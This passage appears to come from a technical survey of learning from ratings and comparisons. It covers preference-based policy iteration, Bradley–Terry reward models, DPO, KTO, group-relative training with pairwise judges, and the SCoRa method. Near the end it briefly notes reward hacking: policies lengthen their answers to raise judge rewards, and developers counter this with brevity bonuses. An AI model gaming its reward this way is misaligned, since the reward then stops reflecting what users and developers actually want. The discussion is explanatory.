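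These rules never trade off toxicity against tumour size. For each pair of doses in a given state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments and applied a sign test, which checks whether one dose won significantly more often than the other. The significance level was 10%, at which 8 wins out of 10 are enough in a one-sided test. If six of the ten pairs are not comparable, one dose has to win all of the remaining four.

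Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, the 2011 conference version of this work, write the underlying rule as

a ≻ₛ b if P(τ_a ≻ τ_b) > P(τ_b ≻ τ_a)

where τ_a is a trajectory that starts with action a in state s and then follows the current policy. This rule counts wins instead of using the dominance between policies that the 2012 paper defines, so the ranker's weighted voting may have to turn cycles into an order.

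The program learned from 1,000 simulated patients, with a choice of four doses each month (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). The researchers then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients. For comparison, they gave every patient one of the four doses throughout, or a random dose each month.

On average, none of these six policies beat another on both toxicity and tumour size. A stricter test also allows mixtures, such as giving half the patients a constant low dose and half a constant high one. Some mixture of constant doses beats random dosing on both measures, but none beats the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin.

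The result is encouraging, but the baselines were weak. Neither constant nor random dosing responds to the patient's condition, so a policy that does should have an advantage. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on Zhao et al.'s rewards, so it is unclear whether replacing the rewards with comparisons helped or hurt.

### The missing Bellman equation

Both experiments rely on a simulator that can return to the same state and try a different action. A hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state to try another treatment, and a robot can't undo a coffee spill. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this requirement "a strong prerequisite". It also kept them from simply applying the method to annotated chess games, because the algorithm needs new comparisons under its current policy and the annotations are about moves in games already played.

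Ordinary reinforcement learning can do without a simulator because of the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over the possible next states. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent can therefore update its estimate after every step without waiting for the run to end.

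Suppose the robot can step left, losing 1 point, into a state where the best action is worth 8, or step right, losing no points, into a state where the best action is worth 6. Without discounting, stepping left is worth 7 and stepping right is worth 6. If the robot had only a ranking of the actions in each state, c would rank first after stepping left and a would rank first after stepping right, but the rankings wouldn't determine which of the two states is better to be in.

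Q-learning is the standard algorithm built on this equation. Fürnkranz and colleagues say the main thing missing for a preference-based version of Q-learning is a preference-based equivalent of the equation. They also left open when preferences between actions in individual states are enough to recover the best overall policy.

Later work has provided part of an answer. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences over probability distributions of complete trajectories. They assume that these preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistent means that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and C is at least as good as a gamble between A and C with the same odds. Under these conditions a best policy exists, and a policy π is optimal if, at every point it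 could face,

D(π) ≽ D(a, then π) for every action a

where D is the distribution of complete trajectories. In words, following π is at least as good as taking any action once and then following π. A planner can find such a policy by starting at the last step and working backwards, and if the preferences come from a reward, the Bellman equation follows. The result also covers some goals that no reward can express, such as minimizing deaths and using toxicity only to break exact ties.

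This theorem shows that the recursion itself doesn't require rewards. But someone has to compare whole probability distributions, which is much harder than comparing two runs. The paper also doesn't include a learning algorithm. The theorem excludes incomparable outcomes, so it doesn't cover the chemotherapy rules. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives a Bellman equation that uses an order relation in place of "greater than", but the equation compares summaries of rewards, so it still needs rewards.

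A more practical substitute is to use the probability of winning as the value. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, do this for chatbots that hold long conversations. Leaving aside a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, their value is

Q(s, a) = the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation to one by a rival policy

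The conversation continues from state s with reply a, while the rival starts from the beginning. The values at one step can be computed from those at the next. If a reply leads half the time to a state with a winning probability of 0.8 and half the time to one with 0.4, the reply's value is 0.6. When the states can be listed in a table, Lang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a policy that no other policy beats once the penalty is taken into account.

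The method does not need a reward, but its values are relative to the rival and change when the rival does. It also assumes that the judge always prefers one of the two conversations, so incomparable outcomes remain a problem.

### Later methods that compare actions

Lang and colleagues deliberately avoid asking for a comparison at each turn. A chatbot that asks the user for more details may look worse than one that answers at once, and a judge can't tell which was better without seeing how the conversation continues. Methods that compare actions state by state have to deal with this problem.

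One way is to assume that the judge can look ahead. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy directly on pairs of actions from the same state. They treat the policy's own probabilities as predictions of the judge's choice:

P(a ≻ₛ b) = π(a | s)^α / (π(a | s)^α + π(b | s)^α)

If the policy chooses a 60% of the time and b 20% of the time, and α = 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers a is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Training adjusts the policy to make the judge's actual choices more likely. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this leads to the best policy for a standard objective, which combines high return with some randomness in the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the true long-term values of the actions, which are what the Bellman equation is used to find.

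Their algorithm matched or exceeded a strong reward-based one on six simulated control tasks. The comparisons in these tests came from Q-values learned from rewards, as in the pendulum experiment. In a separate test without access to the rewards, simulated judges compared whole trajectories instead of single actions.

Another way is to turn the comparisons in each state into numbers and add them up. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026), the learner shows a pair of options in every state it visits, as a shopping site might show two products, and the pair can influence which state comes next. Each option's score is its chance of beating a random opponent in that state, and the algorithm combines the scores over the whole run much as it would combine rewards. This allows an ordinary Q-function, but it treats an 80% chance of winning as equally valuable in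 every state, whether the choice there is trivial or crucial.

Human supervisors can provide comparisons by correcting an agent as it acts. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a person watches an agent and takes over when it is about to go wrong. The algorithm records the person's action as better than the one the agent would have taken. It also applies this comparison to the next few states it predicts the agent would have reached. This works only if the same correction still makes sense in those states. *OHP-RL* (2026) collects the same kind of comparison when a person overrides a robot, and uses it alongside ordinary rewards.

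Other researchers have kept the simulator and let each run continue before comparing them. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, look ahead by simulating two actions at each point in a tree of possible moves. On a sliding-tile puzzle, their method won about as often as one that used numerical scores. But following two actions at every point takes a lot of computation. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) shows that a path of n positions becomes a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 positions, so a path of ten becomes a tree of 1,023.

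*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) avoids this growth by starting a group of eight runs from the same state and comparing them at various times, counting only what happened from each time on. An action scores +1 for every run that its own run beats, −1 for every run that beats it and 0 for ties. The average of these scores determines whether the policy should choose the action more often. If a run beats five of the other seven and loses to two, the action's average is 3/7, or about 0.43.

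Yu proves that, on average, this update favours actions that win more often, which aren't always those with the highest average return. In a simulated moon landing, the method scored 262, against 235 for a standard algorithm with access to the rewards. On a simulated running robot, even an improved version scored only 2,196, against 4,488 for the standard algorithm.

The comparisons in those tests again came from hidden rewards, but Yu also tried a language model as the judge. The lander now had to finish on the left half of the landing pad, which the original reward doesn't require. In all five training runs the policy learned to go left, and 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on that side. However, only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. Before training, the judge had picked the correct side in 98% of test pairs.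 But a policy that is just starting to learn crashes nearly every time, and the judge did little better than chance at choosing between two crashes that were about equally bad.

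## Turning ratings or comparisons into a reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a numerical reward for each action the agent takes. A designer who has only people's judgements can get these numbers by fitting a reward model to the judgements. The model can also score options that nobody has judged. In 2017, Christiano and co-authors used this approach with comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Language model developers later adopted it.

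### Fitting scores to ratings

With ratings, the task is ordinary regression. The reward model r gives each option a score, and training reduces the average of

(r(a) − rating of a)²

If three people rate a chatbot's answer 4, 3 and 2, the best score for that answer on its own is their average, 3.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels need a different loss. The model outputs the probability of a thumbs-up, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss and the one for ratings beside the one for comparisons. The rest of the model can be the same in all three cases. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

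### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison doesn't give the model a target score, so the designer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, options with equal scores each win half the time, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to win. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Elo chess ratings use the same formula in different units.

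The formula can also be used in reverse to turn a record of wins into a gap between scores, which is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose judges compare three of a chatbot's answers. Answer a beats b in 75 of 100 trials, and b beats c in 60 of 100. The gaps are ln(75/25) = 1.10 and ln(60/40) = 0.41. They add up to 1.50, so the model predicts that a beats c about 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. The model's strongest assumption is that gaps add in this way, and the pairwise classifiers for the coffee robot gave an example where they don't.

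In practice, a reward model learns the gaps gradually. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the loser winning. When the gap between a and b is 1.10, each win for a widens it with a push of 0.25, and each win for b narrows it with a push of 0.75. If a wins 75 of 100 trials, the widening pushes total 75 × 0.25 = 18.75 and the narrowing pushes total 25 × 0.75 = 18.75, so the gap does not change overall.

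The three answers could have scores of 1.50, 0.41 and 0. Adding 10 to each gives 11.50, 10.41 and 10, which leaves the gaps, predictions and loss unchanged. Doubling the scores changes the predictions, since a would then beat b 90% of the time. The model therefore produces a cardinal scale without a fixed zero. A wide gap on that scale can reflect a slight preference that nearly all the judges share.

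Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one. It assumes that each option's apparent quality varies from one judgement to the next with a normal distribution, and that the judge picks whichever option seems better at the time. Win rates of 75% and 60% correspond to gaps of 0.67 and 0.25, measured in standard deviations of the difference. Adding these gaps again gives a prediction that a beats c about 82% of the time. The two models' predictions differ mainly for very one-sided pairs.

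### When one option always wins

If a beats b in 100 trials out of 100, no finite gap between their scores is the best fit. A gap of 5 gives this record a probability of 51%, a gap of 10 gives it 99.5%, and wider gaps fit better still. The designer has to regularize the fit, which means adding something that limits the scores. One simple way is to add an imaginary win for each side. The record becomes 101 to 1, and the best-fitting gap is ln(101), or about 4.6.

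In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. If each answer's score were fitted independently, a single win would push the gap between the winner's and loser's scores towards infinity. Reward modelling works because one function computes all the scores from features of the answers, so comparisons of other answers limit each score.

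Even so, a wider gap always lowers the loss. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula to train a model to score generated images. The scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, even after the order was right, until they were near the two ends of the scale. Bai and colleagues then changed the reward so that it stopped increasing once a score was a set margin away from the average score of the other image. The polarization does little harm if the scores only have to rank images, but it makes them poor measures of how good each image is.

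### A test on the same answers

Most tests of whether ratings or comparisons produce a better reward are unfair, because the two come from different datasets with different answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same answers. Annotators rated each of two answers to a prompt on a five-level scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call them equally good.

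After removing pairs on which the annotators disagreed, the researchers had 7,118 comparisons and used 6,766 of them for training. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model with each method and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should score the better of two answers higher.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. The regular version uses only which answer won, not how strongly it was preferred. The margin version subtracts the stated strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3) from the gap between the two answers' rewards, so a "much better" answer needs a bigger lead to reach the same loss. The scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength, as if the pair had occurred that many times.

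| Training method | Feedback used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | Winner | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | Winner and strength | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | Winner and strength | 92.7% |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in it. The table supports this for comparisons that record how strong the preference is, but plain comparisons scored 1.5 points lower than ratings. The annotators rated the answers just before comparing them, with both answers in view, so each judgement may have influenced the other and the test can't fully separate the two formats.

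The comparisons did add information. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A Bradley–Terry model that started from the trained rating model reached 93.7%.

The resulting scores also have different uses. The rating model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best comparison-based model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and they are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

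### Is the Bradley–Terry model necessary?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best answer only has to rank the answers correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. They split each comparison into two examples, one labelled "won" and one labelled "lost". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from a single answer, and its log-odds serve as the reward. The labels don't record which answer each one was compared with, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible answer. But with random pairings, better answers still win more often, so the classifier can recover the order.

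An experiment compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models as reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets, and varying amounts and quality of labels. Each reward model had to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers and lost less accuracy as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human judges often make more errors than that.

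The experiment has two limits. Its labels came from existing reward models with added errors, not from people. It also picked the best of 500, which uses only the order of the scores and so suits the argument for classifiers. A reinforcement learning algorithm that averages rewards, or weighs them against a penalty, also depends on the gaps between scores, which can be very different in two reward models that produce the same order.

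Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing two answers to the same prompt. One model's answers to a single prompt are often much alike, so comparing them provides little information. A reward model can easily label a pair of answers to different prompts, but a person may not know whether a poem is better than a piece of code.

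### Training on differences between ratings

A designer who has numerical ratings can still train on the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps. Suppose two answers to an easy question score 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question score 4 and 3. A model trained on the scores themselves has to fit the five-point gap between the questions, and if it can't represent difficulty, it will fit the gap using some feature of the answers. Training on differences removes the effect of difficulty, because both differences are 1.

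Subtraction can also remove useful information. If nearly all the answers to one question are polite and nearly all the answers to another are rude, few pairs from the same question differ in politeness, so they give little evidence of how much raters value it. Comparing raw scores across the two questions does give that evidence, provided that the questions are otherwise comparable.

For linear models, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is better in every case. They also tested both on answers to 1,000 prompts, scored by three existing reward models, and measured regret, the amount by which the chosen answer falls short of the best one available. Training on differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers, regret was 10% to 24% lower. Annotators who rate two answers per prompt, as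 in HelpSteer2, provide far fewer than 64. Lee and colleagues also note that neither method consistently led to better play in the 2017 Atari experiments.

### Training a policy directly on pairs

A designer can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning for language models. That goal is a high expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage. The penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

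π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

DPO solves this for the reward. Any policy π is the best one for the reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the constant, so this expression can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training then adjusts the policy itself until its implied rewards fit the comparisons.

Suppose β is 1, and the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the other answer 4%. After training, the probabilities are 3% and 2%. They have changed by factors of 1.5 and 0.5, so the implied reward gap is ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the preferred answer wins. Probabilities of 1% and 0.67% would give the same gap, even though the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. This is because the loss, as in any Bradley–Terry model,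 depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it usually learns from comparisons of answers collected before training, so the policy gets no feedback on the new answers it starts to produce. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested how much this matters. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, their starting model scored 55.7. Three versions of DPO scored about 53, and two reinforcement learning algorithms scored 58.6 and 85.0. DPO improved on the starting model in two other tests, but it never beat reinforcement learning. The test wasn't quite fair to DPO, which had only comparisons to learn from, while the reward model had learned from ratings as well.

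*Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) reports the opposite result on a much smaller problem, where a program picks one explanation from a set of candidates. There, DPO could learn from up to 80 pairs in each state, while the reinforcement learning methods sampled one action at a time.

### Training a policy directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

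Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does for single labels what DPO does for pairs. It uses the same implied reward, z = β log(π/π_ref). Since a labelled answer has no opponent, KTO compares z with a baseline z₀, an estimate of the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. The value of an answer is then

- σ(z − z₀) if it got a thumbs-up
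- σ(z₀ − z) if it got a thumbs-down

Training maximizes the average value, which makes the policy more likely to produce approved answers and less likely to produce rejected ones, relative to the baseline. Because σ flattens at both ends, an answer already far from the baseline has little further effect. The developer can also give one kind of label more weight.

KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, or equal numbers of "desirable" and "undesirable" labels. This suits logs from a deployed chatbot, where users see one answer and may click thumbs up or thumbs down.

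### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that learning from comparisons often need not be harder than learning from rewards, even though comparisons contain less information. They place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface works out a reward for each run from comparisons, and the algorithm learns from it as usual.

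1. Start with a set of plausible reward functions. Let the agent act at random once, and keep that run as the reference trajectory τ₀.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory τ, look for a stored answer and return it if there is one.
3. Otherwise, calculate r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every plausible reward. If the results nearly agree, return one of them without asking the judge.
4. If they disagree, have judges compare τ with τ₀ many times. Turn the share of wins into a gap with the link function, and return that gap as the reward.
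5. Remove the reward functions that fit the measured gaps badly.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner might care about spills, about speed, or about both, which gives three plausible rewards. For one new run, the gaps to the reference run under these rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1, so the interface returns 1.1 without asking the owner. For another run, the gaps are 2.0, −0.5 and 0.8, so the interface requests 100 comparisons with the reference run. The new run wins 69 of them, which is a gap of 0.80 under the Bradley–Terry model. Only the third reward fits this result, so the robot needs no more comparisons.

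Comparisons don't set a zero point for reward, so every reward is measured relative to the same fixed reference run. In the setting that Wang, Liu and Jin study, all runs have the same number of steps, so the resulting shift in rewards can't change which policy is best.

They prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after as many runs as it would need with true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the set of plausible rewards is and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on the number of runs. The proof rests on four assumptions:

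- The true reward is in the starting set.
- The judges' choices depend on the difference in reward through a link function that the designer knows.
- That function has a minimum slope, so that a larger gap always produces noticeably more wins.
- The learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards.

The second and third are essential, since without them the comparisons may not determine the best policy. The fourth is mild, and many standard algorithms satisfy it.

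The designer could get rewards from comparisons in two simpler ways. One is to ask the judge about every run, but the judge's work would then grow with the length of training, and the agent would have to wait for each answer. The other is to fit the whole reward first, as language model developers do. That works if good data already exist. Otherwise, the agent has to explore its environment to collect them, which can be as hard as the original problem. With the interface, the learning algorithm does the exploring anyway, and the judge sees only the runs that matter.

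Under this guarantee, the bound on comparisons can be much larger than the bound on runs. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per run, it is at least 640 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on comparisons also depends heavily on the minimum slope. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5, and allowing gaps that wide multiplies the bound by about 1,400. Real problems may need far fewer comparisons than these worst cases, and Wang, Liu and Jin improve the bound by building comparisons into one particular learning algorithm. The proof also assumes that repeated comparisons of the same two runs are independent, which is more realistic for 100 different people than for one owner who answers 100 times.

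Wang, Liu and Jin also consider preferences that no reward can reproduce. They look for a von Neumann winner, which is a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Such a policy always exists. In the earlier example of three policies that beat each other in a circle, choosing one of the three at random with equal chances wins exactly half the time against each. Finding a von Neumann winner amounts to solving a game between two copies of the agent, which existing reinforcement learning methods can do under certain conditions.

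### Scores and comparisons within a group of answers

The choice between ratings and comparisons returns when developers use a language model as the judge during training. Many now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), the group has eight answers, and answer i has the advantage

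Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards + a tiny constant)

If seven answers score 8 and one scores 9, the average is 8.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The best answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Seven scores of 0 and one of 10 would give practically the same advantages. If all eight answers score 8, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

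GRPO therefore ignores how high the scores are overall, which is the main information that separate scoring adds to comparison. It depends heavily on small score differences within the group, where separate scoring tends to be least reliable. This is a good reason to have the judge compare the answers directly and use each answer's share of wins as its reward.

The drawback is the number of judgements. A group of G answers needs G scores but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair. Developers have found several ways to make do with fewer:

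| Method | Judgements for 8 answers | Judgements for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 120 |
| Compare each answer with the next, in a circle | 8 | 16 |
| Split the group into random pairs, judge each pair in both orders | 8 | 16 |
| Hold three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| Rank the whole group at once | 1 | 1 |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a language model from Nvidia, arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with its two neighbors. An answer's result therefore depends heavily on where it happens to be placed. The third-best answer, for example, loses both of its comparisons if it sits between the best two. The judge also gives each answer a helpfulness score, which reduces the effect of placement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method but goes back to comparing every pair, to get a higher-quality training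 signal.

The random pairing method comes from *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026). If the judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, the training step leaves the pair out. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to read all the answers together, reason about them, and return a ranking and a score for each answer in one long call.

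*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods by training a model to write research reports, with eight reports per prompt. In a knockout tournament, each report's reward depends on how many rounds it wins.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time, first pass | Quality after first pass | Quality after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 h | 39.0 | 39.8 |
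| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 | 55.0 |

After the first pass through the training data, comparing every pair beat all five scoring methods but took nearly eight times as long as their average. After the second pass, the best scoring method had caught up, at 50.7. The tournaments reached the highest quality in both passes, but the best number of tournaments differed between passes, and adding a fourth made the model worse in one and better in the other. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The same language model also served as judge in training and in the final evaluation, so the results may favour outputs that this model rates highly.

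When a reward is based on comparisons within a group, the developer also can't follow progress by watching it, because the average share of wins is always one half, however good the answers become. Yang and colleagues had to rely on separate evaluations.

Seeing both options together makes a judge more accurate in some tests but not in others. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which trains a model to generate driving scenes, a judge that compared two images of vehicles picked the preferred one 95% of the time. A judge that used the same underlying network but scored each image separately did so 91% of the time. In the HelpSteer2 test, though, models that read both answers and named the better one reached 90.0% at most, below both kinds of scoring model.

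Training on comparisons still requires watching for reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that answers can quickly grow longer during training, and the three papers that compare answers in a circle, in all possible pairs or in random pairs all add a bonus for brevity. Answers can also grow longer when the reward comes from scoring them individually. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the best policy trained with a scoring model wrote answers about 27% longer than the starting model's.

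Developers can avoid most of the computation that pairwise ranking requires by training the judge on comparisons and the policy on the judge's scores. The original Bradley–Terry reward model works this way. *IRPM* (2026) extends the idea to judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. The judge learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers but scores one answer at a time, so a group of 16 needs 16 judgements instead of the 120 it would take to compare every pair.

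## Using ratings and comparisons together

Many systems collect both ratings and comparisons of the same options. A video site may have far more likes than comparisons, and fitting a model to only one kind of data wastes the other. One model can learn from both if both kinds depend on the same hidden scores.

### One score behind both formats

SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), which Fageot and colleagues introduced in February 2026, gives each option a hidden score u. A comparison depends on the difference between two scores. A rating depends on the difference between one score and a threshold u₀, as if the judge had compared the option with an imaginary one that is only just acceptable. For yes-or-no answers, both formulas take the Bradley–Terry form:

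Pr(a ≻ b) = σ(u(a) − u(b))

Pr(thumbs-up for a) = σ(u(a) − u₀)

The system learns the threshold and the scores together by finding the values that best explain the answers, with mild regularization towards 0.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner gives way a a thumbs-up and then says that way b was better. If the pull corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates change like this:

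| Answers so far | u(a) | u(b) | u₀ | Chance of a thumbs-up for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Thumbs-up for a | 0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | 58% |
| Thumbs-up for a, then b ≻ a | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 69% |

The thumbs-up raises a's score and lowers the threshold, because it could mean either that a is good or that the owner is easy to please. The comparison then raises b's score and lowers a's. The threshold drops a little further, since the owner approved of an option that now looks ordinary. Nobody has rated b, but the model now assigns it a 69% chance of a thumbs-up.

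SCoRa also accepts graded answers, such as a rating between −1 and 1. Fageot and colleagues prove that a rating raises an option relative to the threshold only if the rating is higher than the model predicted. If the model predicted 0.6, a rating of 0.4 lowers the option relative to the threshold, even though 0.4 is a favourable rating.

A model with a single threshold for all judges can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a poor paper. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) links ratings and comparisons more flexibly. It treats ratings as a linear function of the scores derived from comparisons, plus random error, and fits a separate function to each dataset, since one study may use a scale of 1 to 5 and another 0 to 100.

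### When mixing beat a single format

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on simulated judgements of 100 options. They set a price for each format and divided a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons.

In the first experiments, a rating and a comparison each used one unit of the budget, and the program chose the questions at random. Mixing the two did not help. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split recovered the true scores about equally well at every budget, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

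In the later experiments, each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. A few options were now far better than the rest, and accuracy was weighted toward the best options, so one with a true score of 3 counted about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. The program also collected all the ratings first and used them to choose which pairs to compare. Two options with estimated scores of 2 were about 55 times as likely to be paired as two with estimated scores of 0.

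Under these conditions, a mix of ratings and comparisons did best at every budget tested. The gain was largest when the options fell into five groups with related scores and the budget was 100,000. The weighted correlation with the true scores, which is 1 for a perfect result, was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mix. The exact split hardly mattered, as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget.

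Combining ratings with comparisons helps because ratings take little effort to collect but separate the best options poorly. An option 4 points above the threshold gets a thumbs-up 98.2% of the time, and one 5 points above it gets a thumbs-up 99.3% of the time. Telling the two apart would take a great many ratings, but in a direct comparison the better one wins 73% of the time.

Choosing pairs carefully doesn't explain the whole gain. In a further test, the program did worse when it used comparisons in both stages than when it spent about half the budget on ratings first and the rest on comparisons.

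The two sets of experiments differ in how much of the budget each rating or comparison used, how widely the scores were spread, how accuracy was measured and how the program chose pairs, so they don't show how much each difference affected the results. The budgets were also large. Half of a budget of 10,000 covers 50 ratings of every option, but Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one user is unlikely to give even several independent ratings of the same item.

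### Choosing the best few on a fixed budget

Goldberger and Rudi (October 2026) work with much smaller budgets. Their employer has to choose the best k of many applicants, and the loss is the total true score of the best k minus that of the k chosen. Narrowly missing the best applicant therefore costs little. Their model is close to SCoRa, but it uses Thurstone's normal curve and a threshold set in advance. The procedure has five steps:

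1. Keep an estimate of every applicant's score, its uncertainty, and how it is correlated with the other scores.
2. Set a cutoff so that the expected number of applicants above it is k.
3. For every possible rating and comparison, calculate how much it should reduce the expected cost of having applicants on the wrong side of the cutoff. Divide by the price of the question.
4. Ask the question with the highest result, update the estimates, and repeat.
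5. Near the end of the budget, switch to a rule that asks whichever question should most improve the selection immediately.

The rule in the last step is called the knowledge gradient. It works badly earlier because it gives no value to a question whose answer can't by itself change the current top k, even if the answer would help choose later questions.

Ratings come first, although the procedure doesn't require it. With 40 applicants for two places, the program used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, spread almost evenly across applicants at first and then increasingly focused on the stronger ones. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between applicants near the cutoff.

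### What one answer reveals about other options

The correlations in the first step matter because comparisons link the scores. Goldberger and Rudi describe four applicants about whom the employer initially knows nothing. Evaluators report A ≻ B, C ≻ D and then B ≻ C. The table shows how the estimates change under the two formulas above, with the threshold fixed at 0.

| Answers so far | A | B | C | D |
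|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, C ≻ D | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Then B ≻ C | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.41 |
| Then a thumbs-up for B | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The third comparison doesn't involve A or D, but it raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D. If B is better than it seemed, so is A, which beat it. The thumbs-up for B then raises all four estimates, whereas without the comparisons it would have changed only B's. After a more complicated series of comparisons, a rating of B can reverse the estimated order of A and D. A program will therefore undervalue some questions if it values each one only by what it reveals about the applicants in it.

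### Why the average level should not count

Suppose the employer knows that A is exactly 1 point better than B, but not whether their scores are 7 and 6 or 3 and 2. Rating A would reduce the uncertainty about both scores without helping the employer choose between A and B. A comparison gives no information about the average of the two scores, so a rule that rewards every reduction in uncertainty unfairly favours ratings.

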